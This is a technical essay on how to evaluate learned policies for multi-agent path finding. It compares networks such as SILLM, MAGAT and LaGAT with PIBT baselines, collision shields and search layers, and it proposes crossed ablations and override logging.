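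The amount of search is a further setting for search-based opponents. WPPL, which won the 2023 competition, starts from a PIBT plan and improves it by large neighbourhood search. On a random map with 10,000 agents, Choe measured a throughput of 28.3 for WPPL with 2,500 rounds of improvement and 34.3 with 40,000. PIBT, the plain greedy rule, reached 30.2, so WPPL outperformed it only with 40,000 rounds.

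### SILLM with and without its network

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, ran nearly the full procedure on SILLM, their system for lifelong path-finding. They trained its networks on small maps with 600 agents and tested them with 10,000 agents on six large maps: a warehouse, a sorting centre, Paris, Berlin, and two random maps with 10% and 20% obstacles. They tested both SILLM and PIBT with three kinds of guidance:

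- Plain distances are the ordinary cost-to-go.
- Fixed highways give each row and column a preferred direction, alternating from one to the next. A move in that direction costs 1. A move against it costs 3 on most maps and 100,000 in the warehouse and the sorting centre, which makes those lanes practically one-way.
- Traffic-aware guidance comes from an earlier planner, TrafficFlow. It plans a path for each agent and penalises cells and directions that many other agents' paths use. An agent's distance to its goal is then the distance to the nearest point on its path plus the remaining cost along that path.

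Jiang and colleagues divide each method's throughput by the best throughput that any method in the study achieved on the same instance. These are the average scores on the large maps:

| Guidance | PIBT | With the network | Learned contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distances | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Fixed highways | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Traffic-aware | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

*Scalable Imitation Learning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Jiang, 2025) lists throughput for each map separately, and the network has higher throughput in all 18 combinations of map and guidance. This is much better evidence of learning than the results for SSIL, which was only about level with PIBT.

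However, guidance matters as much as the network. It raises PIBT from 0.61 to 0.81 without any learning, which matches the network on plain distances. Comparing unguided PIBT with the guided network would show a gap of 0.33, more than twice what learning contributes when both use guidance.

The two effects also overlap. Starting from unguided PIBT, traffic-aware guidance alone adds 0.20 and the network alone adds 0.19, but together they add only 0.33. Perhaps the network partly learns to spread traffic when it uses plain distances, which guidance also does. The results on individual maps fit this explanation. In the sorting centre, the network raises PIBT's throughput by 32% on plain distances but only 3% with highways, and in the warehouse the gain falls from 41% to 7%. On the random map with 20% obstacles, the gain is still 27% with highways, so the network probably contributes something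 there that one-way lanes do not.

The network is faster, however. On plain distances it takes 0.024 seconds per step using graphics processors, while PIBT with traffic-aware guidance takes 0.570 seconds per step for about the same score.

Unlike the usual CS-PIBT, SILLM's shield tries the network's chosen action first and then ranks the other four as PIBT would. The two runs therefore differ only in the first entry of each agent's list, which makes the comparison unusually clean. But when an agent can't have its first choice, the greedy rule determines the order of its remaining actions. The learned contributions in the table come from a network with this greedy backup, so they don't show how well the network's full ranking would work. Jiang notes that the effect of this change to CS-PIBT on performance still needs testing.

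### What the headline gains include

SILLM's best-known results are average throughput gains of 137.7% over the best earlier learned method and 16.0% over the best search-based one. Neither figure measures the network's contribution alone, and the 137.7% gain is far larger than the matched comparison supports.

The learned opponent is Follower, whose agents follow planned paths that avoid local congestion. Follower doesn't use PIBT, and its agents wait when they would otherwise collide. The 137.7% therefore includes the effects of SILLM's better shield and guidance as well as its network. By the same calculation, plain PIBT beats Follower by 33% on average without any learning, and PIBT with the best guidance for each map beats it by 111%.

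SILLM's main result also uses the best guidance for each map. If PIBT gets the same choice, the throughputs from Jiang's thesis compare as follows:

| Map | PIBT, best guidance | SILLM, best guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting centre | 42.51 (highways) | 43.98 (highways) | 3% |
| Warehouse | 39.34 (highways) | 42.24 (highways) | 7% |
| Paris | 27.51 (traffic-aware) | 31.00 (traffic-aware) | 13% |
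| Berlin | 27.03 (traffic-aware) | 30.52 (traffic-aware) | 13% |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 46.89 (highways) | 53.74 (plain) | 15% |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 33.64 (traffic-aware) | 44.37 (traffic-aware) | 32% |

The average gain is about 14%. That is still a real improvement, though only a tenth of the 137.7%.

Choosing the guidance from the test results inflates the results in both columns. A user would have to choose beforehand, and the small training maps can be misleading. The network did best with highways on the small version of Paris, but on the large version, highways would have given it a throughput of 22.54 instead of 31.00.

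The 16.0% gain over WPPL comes entirely from Paris, Berlin and the random map with 20% obstacles, where SILLM uses traffic-aware guidance. WPPL is slightly ahead on the other three maps. Jiang says this guidance is the main reason SILLM finds better solutions than WPPL. When he added it to WPPL, each step took more than ten seconds. The network's speed therefore makes good guidance practical at this scale, which is useful, but the gain isn't evidence that the network chooses better moves than WPPL would with the same guidance.

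### An independent rerun

Choe later reran SILLM and several competing methods on SILLM's published test cases. Most results were close to the originals, but Follower's changed a great deal, falling from 16.26 to 8.52 in the warehouse, for example. Choe ran Follower's published network, while Jiang and colleagues had retrained it for their maps. The important change for the matched comparison was on the random map with 20% obstacles, where PIBT with traffic-aware guidance rose from 33.64 to 39.62. SILLM with the same guidance hardly changed, going from 44.37 to 44.15. The network's gain on that map, which was the largest in the table above, therefore falls from 32% to 11%.

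Choe does not explain why PIBT did better. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the original eight runs had a standard deviation of 2.32. Different guidance settings seem more plausible. The rerun covers both methods only with plain distances and with traffic-aware guidance, and the network still beats PIBT on every map in both cases. The network's advantage is therefore solid, but its size depends on how well PIBT is set up.

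Faults in published code can also weaken a baseline. Choe found that the released code for OnlineGGO, a system that learns traffic penalties for PIBT, fed the network zeros instead of traffic observations, and fixed this before running it. Copying a score from an earlier paper would carry over any such fault. Rerunning the baseline and comparing the result with the published figure at least gives a tester a chance to notice it.

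### Opponents that were easy to beat

Many earlier papers compared learned policies with planners that guarantee optimal or near-optimal solutions. Finding an optimal solution is NP-hard, so these planners run out of time as the number of agents grows, and a learned policy can win just by producing an answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that most of the leading learned methods would lose to PIBT, which dates from 2019. In their test with 600 agents on small maps, the learned method SCRIMP scored 0.17 and PIBT scored 0.60. Veerapaneni and colleagues also expect modern suboptimal planners to beat the earlier learned methods significantly.

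Follower, an early exception, reportedly beat PIBT on small maps with up to 192 agents. When Jiang repeated the comparison on Follower's own benchmark, Follower beat PIBT only in mazes.

With few agents, optimal planners finish in time, but the agents rarely meet, so almost any method that follows shortest paths does well and the comparison is a poor test of coordination. With many agents, the optimal planners run out of time regardless of the policy's quality. PIBT is a useful baseline in both cases because it is fast enough to run even on crowded instances, where coordination can help most.

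### Simple rules keep improving

A network that beats the 2019 version of PIBT may still lose to a newer rule. Okumura and Nagai, for example, add two tie-breakers to PIBT, called hindrance and regret. Hindrance counts the neighbours an agent would block by moving to a cell that would bring them closer to their own goals. Regret records how much each choice sets back the agents it pushes aside, using about three runs of PIBT within a step.

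On an open map with an agent in every cell, LaCAM, the PIBT-based search planner, solved every instance within a second when it broke ties by hindrance, but none in ten seconds when it broke them randomly. Hindrance also complicates the definition of coordination used here. A network that had learned to avoid hindering its neighbours would beat plain PIBT by responding to other agents, so it would count as coordinating, even though a few lines of code would do the same.

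Yukhnevich and Andreychuk's version, EPIBT, considers short sequences of actions instead of single ones, lets agents reconsider their choices within a step, and reuses the previous step's plan. Looking two steps ahead improved throughput on ordinary grids. EPIBT plans a step in less than a tenth of a second, even with 10,000 agents that have to turn before moving.

Search planners without a neural network have also caught up with SILLM on some maps. In Choe's tests, LLLG, a 2026 planner that combines LaCAM with local guidance, beat SILLM's best results on both random maps, with 54.80 against 53.73 and 45.90 against 44.15. It was much slower, at nearly two seconds per step, and it did worse than plain PIBT in the warehouse, so no single rule or planner is the strongest baseline on every map.

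### Rules written by coding agents

Until recently, it took an expert some time to invent a better rule. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent do it, with people setting the goals and giving some direction. The coding agent changed the planner, ran simulations, looked for the cause of any jams and tried again. The finished program is ordinary code that runs without a neural network.

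The first test used a map from the 2024 League of Robot Runners with 819 free cells and between 100 and 800 robots. At 800 robots, nearly every cell is full. Early versions built on standard PIBT got stuck after completing 54 tasks. Having waiting robots turn in advance towards their next move raised the total to about 2,400. Considering more plans per step raised it to about 3,000, and trying out moves in short simulations raised it above 4,000.

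The final program completed 4,253 tasks on average, 35.0% more than the stronger of the two leading competition entries that Eder and colleagues ran on their own machines. On the four less crowded instances, the gain was between 6.9% and 11.3%. The work took 42.3 hours and cost about $700.

The comparison is careful, with eight paired runs per instance and the same seeds, hardware and one-second limit. But the size of the gain depends heavily on which entry is used for comparison. Against the weaker of the two entries, the gain on the most crowded instance would have been 106%.

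These figures don't carry over directly to a learned policy on an ordinary grid. The robots in this competition have to turn, and the program also decides which robot gets which task, so some of the gain may come from better assignments. The program is tuned to its map, although after retuning on a new map it came within 3.9% of its original throughput. Still, a simple rule is now cheap to improve, so if a network beats plain PIBT by 10%, a few hundred dollars of automated programming might achieve the same gain.

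A second test from the same study shows what happens when only one planner is tuned. The coding agents wrote a planner for warehouses run with equipment from KNAPP, an automation company, and compared it with KNAPP's own. In the one warehouse for which KNAPP had tuned its planner, the new program completed 58.9% more orders. In the five others, for which Eder and colleagues state that KNAPP's planner was not tuned, the gains ranged from 18.5% to about 660%. A learned policy trained separately for each map, as SILLM's networks were, has a similar advantage over an untuned rule.

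### Choosing between plain PIBT and a stronger rule

Plain PIBT is enough to test whether a network's ranking adds anything to the greedy ranking inside a given system. It is also enough when the network performs worse than PIBT, since a stronger rule could only widen the gap.

A claim that learning is the best available method, or that the network coordinates in ways simple rules cannot, requires a stronger baseline than plain PIBT. The easiest is PIBT with hindrance as its tie-breaker, because it changes only the ranking. If the network beats plain PIBT but not this version, it may have learned something real, but a simple rule can replace it. For a claim about overall performance, the comparison should also include a recent planner such as EPIBT or LLLG, with the same time limit and comparable tuning.

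The map matters as well, because PIBT's guarantee doesn't cover maps with dead ends. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk found plain PIBT competitive with the one-step version of EPIBT on a map of Paris but weak on a small random map with dead ends, where agents often failed to find a move and could not reconsider. On such maps, a network can beat PIBT by avoiding this known weakness, so a rule that lets agents revise their choices is a better test. The comparison also needs a stronger rule when robots have to turn before they can move out of the way.

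Some learned systems don't use PIBT. Choe's policy learns from throughput by reinforcement learning, and the simulator cancels any moves that would cause a collision. Its matched baseline is the greedy rule with the same cancellations. PIBT resolves collisions much better, so it is a separate, harder baseline for this policy. On the random map with 20% obstacles, Choe's policy reached a throughput of 47.52, compared with 30.19 for plain PIBT and 39.62 for PIBT with traffic-aware guidance.

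## Separating the policy from the collision shield and the search around it

A matched greedy baseline changes the ranking of actions but keeps the shield fixed, so it measures what learning contributes under that shield only. The contribution can be quite different under another shield. A network that has learned to dodge its neighbours may look excellent when colliding agents just wait, yet add nothing when PIBT's priority scheme does the dodging. Detecting this requires a crossed ablation, in which the tester varies the policy and the layers around it separately and runs every combination.

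### Rows, columns and formulas

The rows of the table are four ways of ranking actions:

- The greedy rule is the baseline.
- A random order of the five actions gives the layer no sense of direction. In one-shot path-finding with CS-PIBT it should solve almost nothing. If it does well, the layer contains distance information of its own. SILLM's shield might well fail this check, because it sorts four of each agent's five actions by cost-to-go, whatever the network proposes.
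- A weak network, much smaller or without communication, shows whether the layer still separates good networks from poor ones.
- The full network is the policy under test.

Each layer has a column: the naive shield, CS-PIBT, and a search such as LaCAM that is guided by the ranking under test. Some systems come with their own shield, which should get its own column. In SCRIMP and EPH, for example, a lower-priority agent draws a new action if its first one would make it collide with a higher-priority agent. Veerapaneni and colleagues point out that this stops working well when several agents collide at once.

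Let S(p, c) be the score of policy p under layer c. Three quantities follow.

Learned contribution under layer c: L(c) = S(learned, c) − S(greedy, c)

Contribution of replacing layer c₁ with layer c₂, for policy p: C(p) = S(p, c₂) − S(p, c₁)

Interaction: I = L(c₂) − L(c₁) = C(learned) − C(greedy)

The two expressions for the interaction are equal because both contain the same four scores. Suppose a test produces these success rates:

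| | Naive shield | CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 10% | 80% |
| Learned policy | 60% | 85% |

The learned policy beats the greedy rule by 50 points under the naive shield and by 5 under CS-PIBT. Replacing the naive shield with CS-PIBT adds 70 points to the greedy rule and 25 to the learned policy. The interaction is −45 points either way, so the gains from the network and the better shield largely overlap.

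The network and the shield together raise the result by 75 points, from 10% to 85%, and there is no single correct way to divide that improvement between them. If the network is added first, it contributes 50 points and the shield contributes 25. If the shield is added first, it contributes 70 and the network contributes 5. A paper can therefore make either part look important by choosing the order.

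The bottom row alone shows that CS-PIBT helps the network, but not that the greedy rule does nearly as well with CS-PIBT. The left column alone would suggest that learning accounts for most of the performance, and the right column alone that the network has learned almost nothing. The network has clearly learned to avoid collisions, though, which matters on robots that can't run the shield.

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, and this limit can create a false interaction. If the greedy rule already solves 95% of the instances, no layer can add more than 5 percentage points. The number of agents should therefore be high enough to keep most cells well below 100%, but not so high that every cell drops to zero.

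### MAGAT, a small network and PIBT

Veerapaneni and colleagues ran many of the experiments in this table in the paper that introduced CS-PIBT, and Veerapaneni repeats the results in his thesis. The test map has 32 by 32 cells with 10% random obstacles. Each result combines 25 sets of starts and goals with five random seeds.

The full network is MAGAT, whose agents exchange messages and learn how much weight to give each neighbour's messages. Its developers trained it on 20-by-20 maps with 10 agents. The weak network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. Its agents do not communicate, but it receives the positions of the four nearest agents and maps of their cost-to-go. Veerapaneni and colleagues trained it on EECBS solutions for the same map they tested it on, because it could not generalise to new maps.

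These are the success rates with 200 agents, about a fifth as many agents as cells:

| Ranking of actions | Naive shield | CS-PIBT | LaCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule (cost-to-go) | not run | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Random order | not run | not run | not run |
| Small network | not run (0 with 50 agents) | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| MAGAT | 0 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

In MAGAT's row, replacing the naive shield with CS-PIBT raises the success rate from 0 to 0.59, and LaCAM raises it further to 0.87, all with the same network weights. In recordings of the runs, the naive shield mostly let only the agents at the edge of a crowd move. CS-PIBT also moved the agents inside the crowd and made it easier for agents to get past others resting on their goals, without the network having to learn either behavior.

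In the CS-PIBT column, MAGAT and the small network both score below PIBT, the greedy rule. PIBT solves 0.83, and the two networks have the same score, so the learned contribution is −0.24 for each. Under LaCAM, the learned contribution is −0.13 for MAGAT and −0.01 for the small network.

The two networks differ much more under the naive shield. With 50 agents, MAGAT solves 90% of the instances and the small network solves none; the small network can handle only about 10 agents. With CS-PIBT, MAGAT solves 100% of the 50-agent instances and the small network 92%, and the gap disappears at 200 agents. MAGAT had evidently learned something about avoiding collisions that the small network had not, and CS-PIBT made most of it redundant. Communication may explain MAGAT's advantage, but the networks also differ in size, inputs and training data.

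Going from CS-PIBT to LaCAM adds 0.28 to MAGAT's success rate and 0.17 to the greedy rule's, an interaction of +0.11. This interaction would be a poor guide to what the network contributes. The greedy rule reached 1.00, so it could not have gained more than 0.17. The interaction also combines the sampling error of four success rates. Its standard error is about 0.06 even if all 125 runs in each cell are independent, and they are not, because five runs share each set of starts and goals.

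### Path costs, missing cells and unequal limits

Success rates leave out how directly the agents travel. The same experiment recorded the average path cost per agent, counting only instances that every method with a success rate of at least 50% had solved:

| Agents | PIBT | MAGAT with CS-PIBT | Small network with CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.9 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
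| 200 | 34.5 | 41.1 | 34.7 |

MAGAT's paths are 9% shorter than PIBT's with 50 agents and 4% shorter with 100, while the success rates are nearly equal (1.00 against 0.98, and 0.97 against 0.98). The learned policy therefore contributes something even under a smart shield. With 200 agents, however, MAGAT's paths are 19% longer than PIBT's. MAGAT trained with one agent for every 40 cells, and this map with 200 agents is about eight times as crowded, which is far outside its training conditions. The small network's path lengths stay within about 4% of PIBT's throughout, which would fit a slightly noisy greedy rule.

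The random row is missing altogether, but the most important missing cell is the greedy rule with the naive shield. Without it, no one can calculate MAGAT's learned contribution under the naive shield, or the interaction between learning and CS-PIBT. The greedy rule would probably do badly there, because agents deadlock when they keep proposing the same colliding moves. If it solved close to none of the 50-agent instances, MAGAT's learned contribution would be nearly 0.90 under the naive shield, compared with 0.02 under CS-PIBT.

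The limits also differed, with MAGAT given the step limit from its original paper and the other methods given 60 seconds. The C++ version of CS-PIBT took 0.05 milliseconds per step for 200 agents, so PIBT could in principle take hundreds of thousands of steps before time ran out. The small network had the same 60 seconds but spent most of them computing its output. Some of PIBT's lead over MAGAT in success may come from late successes that a step limit would have cut off. The experiment would have to be rerun with one step limit for every cell before the gap of 0.24 could count as a measurement of learning.

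### Which distances the greedy rule uses

MAGAT does not receive the cost-to-go, so a baseline matched to its inputs would not receive it either. The published table also includes PIBT with Manhattan distances, which add up the rows and columns between two cells and ignore walls, and this version solved none of the 50-agent instances. MAGAT's learned contribution under CS-PIBT with 50 agents is therefore 0.02 if the greedy rule has the true distances and 1.00 if it has only Manhattan distances.

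The larger figure shows that MAGAT can find its way around obstacles without a distance map. This skill is useful, but it isn't coordination, because an agent alone on the map needs it too. A test of coordination should therefore give the greedy rule the true cost-to-go whenever the map is known, even if the network doesn't use it.

LaCAM with Manhattan distances solved every 50-agent instance, but its solutions averaged 132 steps per agent instead of 25.7. Success rates alone would not show this difference.

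Veerapaneni and colleagues also tried slightly wrong distances, multiplying each cost-to-go by a random number between 1 − K/100 and 1. PIBT failed completely at K = 10. LaCAM did reasonably well at K = 6 but produced much longer paths at K = 7, and from K = 7 onwards MAGAT outperformed both. Small errors have such a large effect because the distances from neighbouring cells to the goal differ by only one step. For an agent 20 steps from its goal, an error of just over 5% can make waiting look better than moving closer. If a robot cannot compute accurate distances, for instance because it knows only part of the map, the greedy row could be far weaker and a learned policy more valuable.

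### LC-MAPF with and without CS-PIBT

Vyaltsev and colleagues first compared LC-MAPF, the communicating policy, with other policies using only the simulator's own wait rule. They then reran LC-MAPF and four strong rivals with CS-PIBT. The rivals were the largest MAPF-GPT, with 85 million parameters; MAPF-GPT-DDG, a smaller, fine-tuned version of it; MAGAT+; and HMAGAT, a relative of MAGAT in which groups of agents, not only pairs, exchange information.

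Without the CS-PIBT collision shield, LC-MAPF matched or beat the other policies' success rates on all four types of map and usually had the lowest costs. With the shield, the ranking depended on the map and the measure. On random maps, MAPF-GPT had the highest success rate but a much worse median cost than HMAGAT, which had the best median cost and the lowest success rate. HMAGAT gained the most from the shield overall, especially in cost.

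So the ranking of networks without a shield does not predict their ranking with one. In the crossed table, the shield's contribution C(p) differs a lot between policies. A policy that collides often but otherwise has good preferences can gain more from CS-PIBT than one that already avoids most collisions.

In one case, mazes with few agents, MAPF-GPT solved fewer instances with CS-PIBT than without it. Vyaltsev and colleagues suggest that this happens because MAPF-GPT's input includes the agent's recent actions. When the shield overrides an action, the history contains a move the network did not choose, so the network may face combinations of situation and history that never occurred in training.

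This explanation is plausible but not established. The simulator's waits also put actions into the history that the network did not choose, so the explanation holds only if CS-PIBT's moves confuse the network more than forced waits do. LC-MAPF's input also contains recent actions, so it should have the same weakness. The harm appeared with few agents, where overrides are rarer, although the shield's benefits may outweigh the harm in larger groups. A direct test would record the network's proposed actions in the history instead of the executed ones, or blank out the history after each override. If either change restored the lost success, the explanation would be right.

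### The dispute over shielded evaluation

Researchers disagree about whether to report a learned policy's results with a smart collision shield. Veerapaneni and colleagues argue that learned policies should always use one, such as CS-PIBT, because it needs no retraining, takes little computing time and greatly improves results. Leaving it out penalises a network for one-step collisions that a fast procedure can resolve. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* follows this advice and uses CS-PIBT with all the imitation-learning policies it compares, unless it states otherwise.

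Vyaltsev and colleagues first report results for the policies without CS-PIBT, then report the shielded results separately. They do this mainly because the shield changes the agents' actions, which makes it hard to tell how good the policy is. They also object that CS-PIBT is centralised and relies on priorities, while their policy is meant to run on each agent separately.

The two sides partly disagree about a fact. Veerapaneni and colleagues consider CS-PIBT decentralised because only agents in conflict have to communicate. That is true, but a push can pass through a whole line of agents and then back again before any of them moves. In a dense crowd, many agents may therefore need to exchange messages within a single step. LC-MAPF limits communication to four rounds, with at most 13 messages per agent in each, including the agent's own. Whether a group of robots can run the shield depends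 on its network connection, and a tester should state what the intended robots can do. (In LC-MAPF's own trial with real robots, a central system shared all the positions, so CS-PIBT would have been possible there.)

To measure coordination, the greedy rule has to be scored alongside the policy, both with and without the shield. A high unshielded score may reflect collision avoidance that a short program like CS-PIBT can replace, and a high shielded score may be due to that program rather than the policy. I would prioritize the shielded comparison, because a network that does no better than the greedy rule under CS-PIBT has little practical value wherever CS-PIBT can run.

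 The unshielded cells matter most for robots that cannot run it, and for finding out what the network has learned about collisions.

### Search layers and LaGAT

Adding a search layer makes the success rate less informative about the policy. When a policy guides LaCAM, it affects only the order in which the search tries arrangements and never rules any out. Given enough time and memory, LaCAM would therefore solve every solvable instance with any ranking, even a random one. Because the policy's contribution to success shrinks towards zero as the time limit grows, solution cost and planning time are better measures when the policy is run with LaCAM. Planning time must include the network's own computation, because a slow network leaves less time for search.

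*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (AAAI 2026) describes LaGAT, which puts MAGAT+ inside LaCAM. The network is trained on 21,000 instances, mostly mazes, and then fine-tuned on 1,000 instances from the map where it will run. LaGAT uses strict ordering rather than sampling, because sampling leads to wasteful moves. Strict ordering can make agents repeat the same moves forever, so LaGAT also detects deadlocks. If an agent away from its goal returns to a recent cell with the same neighbours around it, the search goes back and ranks that agent's actions greedily instead.

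The ablation removes one part at a time on the most crowded instances of three maps. Two of the variants belong in the crossed table:

| Ranking of actions | CS-PIBT | LaCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | not in the ablation | LaGAT without neural guidance |
| MAGAT+ | LaGAT without search | full LaGAT |

According to *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, LaGAT needs all its parts to combine high success with low cost. Pre-training and fine-tuning matter most for solving instances, while neural guidance and search, especially deadlock detection, mainly reduce cost. In the search column, then, the learned component lowers cost, unlike MAGAT's with 200 agents in the earlier experiment. The PIBT cell is missing, so we can't calculate whether guidance helps more with search than without it.

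The comparison with lacam3, the strongest planner of the LaCAM family, controls well for another layer, the large neighbourhood search. Both planners can use their remaining time to improve a first solution with this search, and both used the same version of it. LaGAT's solution costs were clearly lower on the dense maps, before and after this improvement. On a large, sparse map from a computer game, lacam3's first solutions were slightly better, and the final results were about equal.

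Deadlock detection makes it harder to tell how much of full LaGAT's performance comes from the network, because the network ranks the actions of most agents but the greedy rule takes over for those that get stuck. Adding deadlock detection to greedy LaCAM would be a useful control. It would leave the ranking the same, but detection also makes the search discard its constraints and revisit earlier arrangements, which could help by itself.

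### PRIMAL3's ablation

*PRIMAL3* reports an ablation on 32-by-32 mazes with 64 agents:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.5% |
| Original PIBT shield instead of the modified one | 88.0% |
| Training without the expert, LaCAM3 | 77.0% |
| Also without communication between agents | 48.0% |
| Also without hand-made path and map features | 23.5% |

The first change tests the layer and lowers the score by 5.5 points. The modified shield has both new priorities and a new way of choosing fallback actions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. The remaining changes weaken the network or its training, so they compare weak networks with stronger ones in a single column.

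The fall from 77.0% to 48.0% shows that communication helps this network a great deal, but not that the network beats the greedy rule, because a weakened network can do worse than PIBT. The ablation has no PIBT row. The full system's lead over PIBT would be 53.5 points if PIBT solved 40% of these mazes, but 3.5 points if it solved 90%. The ablation also has no run without any form of PIBT, so it can't show how much the system depends on PIBT.

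The share of agents that reached their goals stayed fairly high in most versions, even when the success rate fell sharply. A few blocked agents are enough to fail an instance. Reporting both measures helps to distinguish a policy that gets most agents to their goals from one that doesn't.

### Logging the shield's overrides

Scores show how much a layer changes the result. A log of overrides shows how often it changes the actions themselves. For every agent and step, the program should save the action the policy proposed and the action the agent carried out. Then:

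override rate = agent-steps where the two actions differ / all agent-steps

When the action order is sampled, the proposed action is the first one drawn, which may not be the most probable. Comparing the executed action with the most probable one would therefore count sampling noise as shield interventions. Agents resting on their goals need to be counted separately, because they add many easy steps that make the intervention rate look low.

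A lower override rate means that the proposals were easier to carry out together, but the result may be no better, as the three-agent example shows. With strict ordering, the network proposes b1 for Red, b2 for Green and b1 for Blue. The shield changes only Blue's action, to a wait, so it overrides one agent in three. The greedy rule, when its tie falls to b1, proposes b1, c1 and b1. The shield sends Green to b2 and makes Blue wait, so it overrides two agents in three. Each agent ends up in the same cell in both cases.

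None of the evaluations described here publishes override rates, but LC-MAPF's collision counts come close. Each collision makes the simulator turn at least one move into a wait. In a warehouse test that Vyaltsev and colleagues ran to study communication, the standard version of LC-MAPF had these results:

| Agents | Success rate | Collisions per run | Collisions per 100 agent-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
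| 32 | 1.00 | 5.4 | at least 0.13 |
| 96 | 1.00 | 79.5 | at least 0.65 |
| 160 | 1.00 | 486.7 | at least 2.4 |
| 192 | 0.94 | 1,175.1 | at least 4.8 |

The last column divides by the maximum of 128 steps per run, so the true rates are higher if runs finished early. From 32 to 160 agents, the success rate stays at 100% while collisions per agent-step rise about eighteenfold, so the success rate doesn't reflect how much more often the simulator intervenes.

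The log should also record whether each override was a forced wait, a push by a higher-priority agent or a detour around a reserved cell. The executed action's rank in the policy's preferences shows how far the shield moved the agent from its first choice, and when an agent gets its fifth choice, the shield has mostly determined the move.

A tester can map where overrides happen by dividing the number of overrides in each cell by the number of visits to it. High rates at corridor entrances and junctions mean that the shield is determining which agent goes first, a decision that a coordinating policy should help make. High rates in open space suggest that the network does not respond to nearby agents. The analysis also needs to account for crowding. On a grid, two agents can collide in the next step only if they are at most two moves apart, so only the 12 cells within that distance of an agent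 matter. Steps with no other agent in those cells provide little information about collision avoidance, so excluding them from the override rate makes the comparison between sparse and crowded runs fairer.

The greedy rule's override rate under the same conditions is the baseline for these numbers. If the shield overrides the network as often as it overrides the greedy rule, and in the same places, the network has probably not learned to avoid the conflicts that the shield resolves.

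When a search runs around the policy, the log needs a few more entries. LaCAM can force an agent into a particular cell, and LaGAT can replace the network's ranking with the greedy one. The log should count both events along the final solution and, separately, in the arrangements that the search tried and abandoned. For LaGAT, the most informative figure would be the share of agent-steps in the final solution that used the greedy ranking, because the network's ranking did not directly determine those moves.

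## Comparing the policy's choices with the greedy rule's, decision by decision

Two policies can reach the same success rate while choosing different actions at most of the junctions. A more direct check compares their individual decisions, each of which is one agent's choice among five actions at one step.

Papers on imitation learning often report accuracy, the share of decisions in which the policy picks the expert's action. Accuracy is a poor measure of coordination because most expert actions are easy to predict: a good expert usually moves an agent nearer its goal, and an agent that has arrived usually waits. About half of SSIL's labels were waits, for example, so its 89% accuracy is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems.

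Accuracy also depends on which decisions a team keeps. *MAPF-GPT* discarded 80% of the waits on goals from its data because almost 40% of the expert's actions were waits. *MAPF-World* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept these waits in part of its training data because its model also learns to predict what an agent will observe next. Suppose 40 of every 100 decisions are waits on goals, and a policy gets all of these and 48 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is 88%. Discarding 80% of the waits on goals leaves 68 decisions, of which the same policy gets 56 right, so its accuracy drops to 82%.

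### Agreement, departures and accuracy

An agent's greedy set contains every action that leads to the lowest available cost-to-go. At the start of the three-agent example, Red's set contains the moves to b1 and a2, Green's the move to c1, and Blue's the move to b1. When an agent is on its goal, its set contains only waiting.

The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the policy's first choice is in the greedy set. Any other first choice is a departure. The expert also has an agreement rate, and the expert's departures are the decisions that a purely greedy policy always gets wrong.

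Let q be the share of decisions in which the expert departs from the greedy rule. Then:

accuracy = (1 − q) × α + q × δ

α is the policy's accuracy when the expert's action is greedy, and δ is its accuracy when the expert departs from the greedy rule. When the expert's action is greedy, any action in the greedy set counts as correct, so random tie-breaking doesn't lower the score. A policy that always follows the greedy rule has α = 1 and δ = 0, so its overall accuracy is 1 − q, where q is the share of decisions in which the expert departs from the rule.

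In an invented example with 1,000 decisions, the expert departs from the greedy rule in 120, so q = 0.12. The table lists how many decisions each policy gets right.

| Policy | Waits on goals (500) | Other greedy expert actions (380) | Expert departures (120) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 500 | 380 | 0 | 88% |
| Policy A | 500 | 380 | 10 | 89% |
| Policy B | 500 | 300 | 90 | 89% |

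Policy A differs from the greedy rule in ten decisions. Policy B reproduces three quarters of the expert's departures from the rule, but it also departs 80 times when the expert doesn't. Both policies have an accuracy of 89%, but δ is 8% for A and 75% for B. Any δ from 8% to 100% is compatible with that accuracy here. Leaving out the 500 waits lowers the accuracy of both policies to 78% and the greedy rule's to 76%, but accuracy still doesn't distinguish A from B.

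Another useful measure is the share of a policy's departures from the greedy rule that match the expert's. All ten of Policy A's departures match. If Policy B chose the greedy action in the 30 cases where it missed the expert's departure, it departed 170 times and matched the expert in 90 of those cases, or 53%.

How ties are scored can change the result a lot. Suppose 200 of the 380 greedy moves had two equally good options and only the expert's exact choice counted as correct. A greedy rule that broke ties randomly would fail to match the expert on about 100 of these moves and score 78%. A network could then gain up to ten percentage points just by learning that the expert's program tends to move vertically before horizontally.

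The comparison should count waits separately from moves away from the goal. An agent that waits behind a blocked cell does what the naive shield would have made it do anyway. Stepping aside, as Green does, is less likely to happen by accident and harder to replace with a simple shield.

A low δ does not prove that a policy fails to coordinate, because several joint actions may be good. In the one-lane corridor that Vyaltsev and colleagues used to test DMM, either agent can go first. If the expert sends one agent first and the policy always sends the other, both of the policy's decisions are scored as wrong, even though it still solves the corridor. A high δ also does not guarantee that the agents' choices are compatible.

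### Collecting the decisions

The decisions should come from the policy's own runs, including failed ones. The expert's solutions leave out situations that the policy's mistakes create, such as two agents moving back and forth in front of each other.

The expert then has to plan from the positions the policy reached. Veerapaneni and colleagues did this to collect extra training data for SSIL, using ten steps from each run, whether or not the run had succeeded. The same procedure works for testing. EECBS will run out of time on some of these positions, probably the most crowded ones, so a report should state how many EECBS left unsolved.

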